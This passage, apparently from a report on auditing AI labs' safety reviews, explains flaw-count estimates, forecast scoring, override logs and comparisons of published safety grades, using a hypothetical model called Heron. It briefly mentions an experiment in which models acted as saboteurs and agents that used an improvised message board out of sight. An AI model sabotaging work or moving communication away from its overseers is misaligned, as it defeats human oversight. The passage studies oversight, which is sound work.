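The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so the estimate comes out too low when both teams tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose Heron has 100 flaws. Each team has a 60% chance of finding any of the 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 60 hard ones. On average, each team finds 30 flaws and 15 flaws appear on both lists, which gives an estimate of 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. Together the teams have missed 55 flaws, but the estimate implies they have missed only 15. Flaws that neither team could find, such as those that appear only in a language nobody on either team speaks, do not affect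 the estimate.

Software engineers have checked this method against documents whose defects they could count. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) found that the estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*). They recommend a version of the method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a student project, reports estimates that were too low after one inspection but too high after two. The estimates were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

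A lab should likewise treat a large estimate as a good reason to keep testing, but it shouldn't stop just because the estimate is small. A model's flaws are also harder to count than a document's, because testers may disagree about whether two bad answers have the same cause.

Teams can make the estimate misleadingly low by sharing hints, which increases the overlap between their lists. A manager can accidentally make it far too high by assigning one team to look for hacking and the other for help with weapons, because their lists will hardly overlap.

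### Failures that reviewers missed

A lab also learns about its review from flaws that appear after a release. It should record why the review did not prevent each one, because the remedies differ. Reviewers may never have looked for the problem, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. They may have tested for it and found nothing, in which case the test needs work. Someone may have seen it but failed to warn the right person, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. Or the leaders may have known about the flaw and accepted it, in which case the reviewers did their job.

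The share of known flaws that reviewers caught before release is easy to calculate, but it depends on when the lab stops counting. If reviewers caught 42 flaws in Heron and users reported eight more in the first 90 days after release, the share would be 84%. If another 12 came to light by the end of the year, it would drop to 68%.

The number of faults found also depends on how many people use the model. Hundreds of millions of users will expose faults that 200 vetted customers would never run into, so the review of a restricted model will look better even if it was no more thorough. A company can also lower this number by making faults harder to report or by calling them "known limitations". For catastrophic failures, a lab can't wait for a count to show whether its review works, because it may suffer only one.

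### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

Reviewers constantly make predictions, but usually in terms too vague to check, such as "low risk". A lab could ask them for probabilities instead. Before Heron's release, each adviser might estimate the chance that someone will publish a working bypass for its filter within 30 days.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, the lab counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose a filter fails within 30 days in two of ten releases. One adviser gave every release a 10% chance of failure, and another gave 60% to the two that failed and 10% to the rest:

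first adviser: (2 × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.17

second adviser: (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.04

Someone who knew only that a fifth of filters fail, and predicted a 20% chance of failure every time, would score 0.16. The first adviser did slightly worse, so her forecasts added nothing to the base rate. The second could tell the weak filters from the strong ones.

Bowman's judgements in the sabotage experiment can be scored this way. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model, which gives a score of about 0.10 or better. A forecast of 50% for all five models would have scored 0.25. Five models are far too few to establish his skill, but a lab that recorded such forecasts in every audit would soon have dozens.

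If an adviser predicts that Heron will cause serious harm and the lab withholds it, nobody finds out whether she was right. The lab would then score her mainly on the models it released, where her warnings had failed to persuade anyone. It can reduce this problem by also asking her to predict things it will observe whether or not it releases the model, such as whether the red team will get past a new filter within a week or what an outside evaluator will find. It can also score the forecast it made before training that Heron may reach the threshold for cyberattacks, because tests will later show whether it did.

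Reviewers can improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so the lab should ask the same questions at every release. It also should not tie pay closely to the score. If it did, a reviewer who predicts that a filter will fail would have a reason to hope it does, and perhaps to stop helping to fix it.

### What happened to the advice

A lab can record each recommendation its advisers make and whether the leaders accepted, changed or overrode it. An outsider could use the record to check whether the leaders ever follow advice that is inconvenient for the company. If the advisers recommended full release 40 times and the leaders agreed every time, the perfect acceptance rate wouldn't show that the advisers had any influence. A few cases in which advisers asked for a delay or a restriction and got it would be much better evidence.

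People can easily distort the record without lying. Suppose Heron's advisers draft a recommendation to release the model only to vetted customers. An executive tells them informally that this is unacceptable, and they change it to a full release with extra monitoring. The leaders approve, and the log lists the recommendation as "accepted". To catch this, the lab would have to date and keep the advisers' first written recommendation before anyone outside the group comments on it. The lab would still miss advisers who soften the first draft without being asked.

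Advisers can also pad the record with trivial requests that leaders will happily grant. METR's practice of grading each objection by importance would help, because the lab could then report on the serious ones separately.

The leaders should write down their reasons for each override and what they expect to happen. If no incident followed, that would not prove them right, just as a release without incidents does not prove that its review was good. But if their expectations were wrong in the same way several times, the board would have grounds to limit their power to override.

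### Grades for published policies

Outsiders have almost none of these records, so they mostly grade what companies publish. Three recent studies do this in different ways.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven independent experts assigned grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They relied mainly on public documents, along with survey answers from the five companies that replied. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

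Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded only the text of twelve safety policies for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. On each of their 65 criteria, they gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". None of the policies did well. All of them scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to inform the company's understanding of how harm could occur, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

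In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had published evidence of keeping the commitments they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and counted missing evidence as a "no". Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average score of 17%, though some may have kept their protections private for security reasons.

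| | AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks study | White House commitments study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Policies, published tests, incidents and survey answers | The text of safety policies | Companies' own public evidence of keeping eight promises |
| Evidence up to | June 3, 2026 | 2025 | December 31, 2024 |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% |
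| Middle | Median 0.88, a D− | Median 18% | Average 53% |
| Lowest | Mistral, F (0.33) | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% |

The studies can rank the same companies differently. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind for its written policy (21% to 20%) but well below it in the index, which also covers research and testing. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

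These grades are useful for comparing promises and pressing companies to disclose more, but they are weak evidence about whether a review works. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests, using evidence from no later than June 3. By then, OpenAI staff had seen agents using the improvised message board, but the index's experts had no way to know that the warning was not leading to action.

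A company can raise its grade by publishing more, whether or not it changes what it does. The SaferAI researchers calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the strongest commitment any competitor had made on each criterion. It could do much of that by copying text. They also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy promised to share test results. A lab with a good review but a short policy would get a poor grade.

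The institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. The effect of this change would depend on how often they do so, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

### A minimal set of records

A lab could keep four records without revealing how to attack its models, and publish a summary of them each year.

| Record | When staff write it | What the lab publishes | How to make gaming harder |
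|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Before the review starts, in a sealed list | Number planted, number found and false alarms, by type of flaw | Someone outside the review chooses the flaws and the date |
| Forecasts | Before the test or release they concern | The standard questions, the scores, and the score for always guessing the average | The questions stay the same from release to release |
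| Recommendations | When advisers first agree on one, before leaders respond | Numbers accepted, changed and overridden, by seriousness | An auditor compares first versions with final ones |
| Missed failures | Within 30 days of discovery, including failures in internal use | Numbers by severity and by reason for the miss | Definitions and counting periods stay fixed |

The table omits two-team estimates because they require the lab to pay for the same search twice. The lab could save them for its most dangerous models.

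Most of this takes little extra work, since advisers already write recommendations and staff already investigate failures. Planting flaws would take the most work, but a lab could start with a few false claims in safety cases and a few invented alerts each year. Publishing the results would be harder for the company's lawyers to accept, because a plaintiff could quote a list of overrides or missed failures in court. A lab could show the full records to its board and an outside auditor and publish only the totals.

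Nobody should use the totals to rank labs. A company that plants difficult flaws will have a lower catch rate than one that plants easy ones, so it would rank lower for testing its reviewers properly. The totals are more useful for tracking one lab over time. If Heron's reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted flaws last year and 8 of 20 equally difficult ones this year, the leaders should find out why before they rely on the next review.
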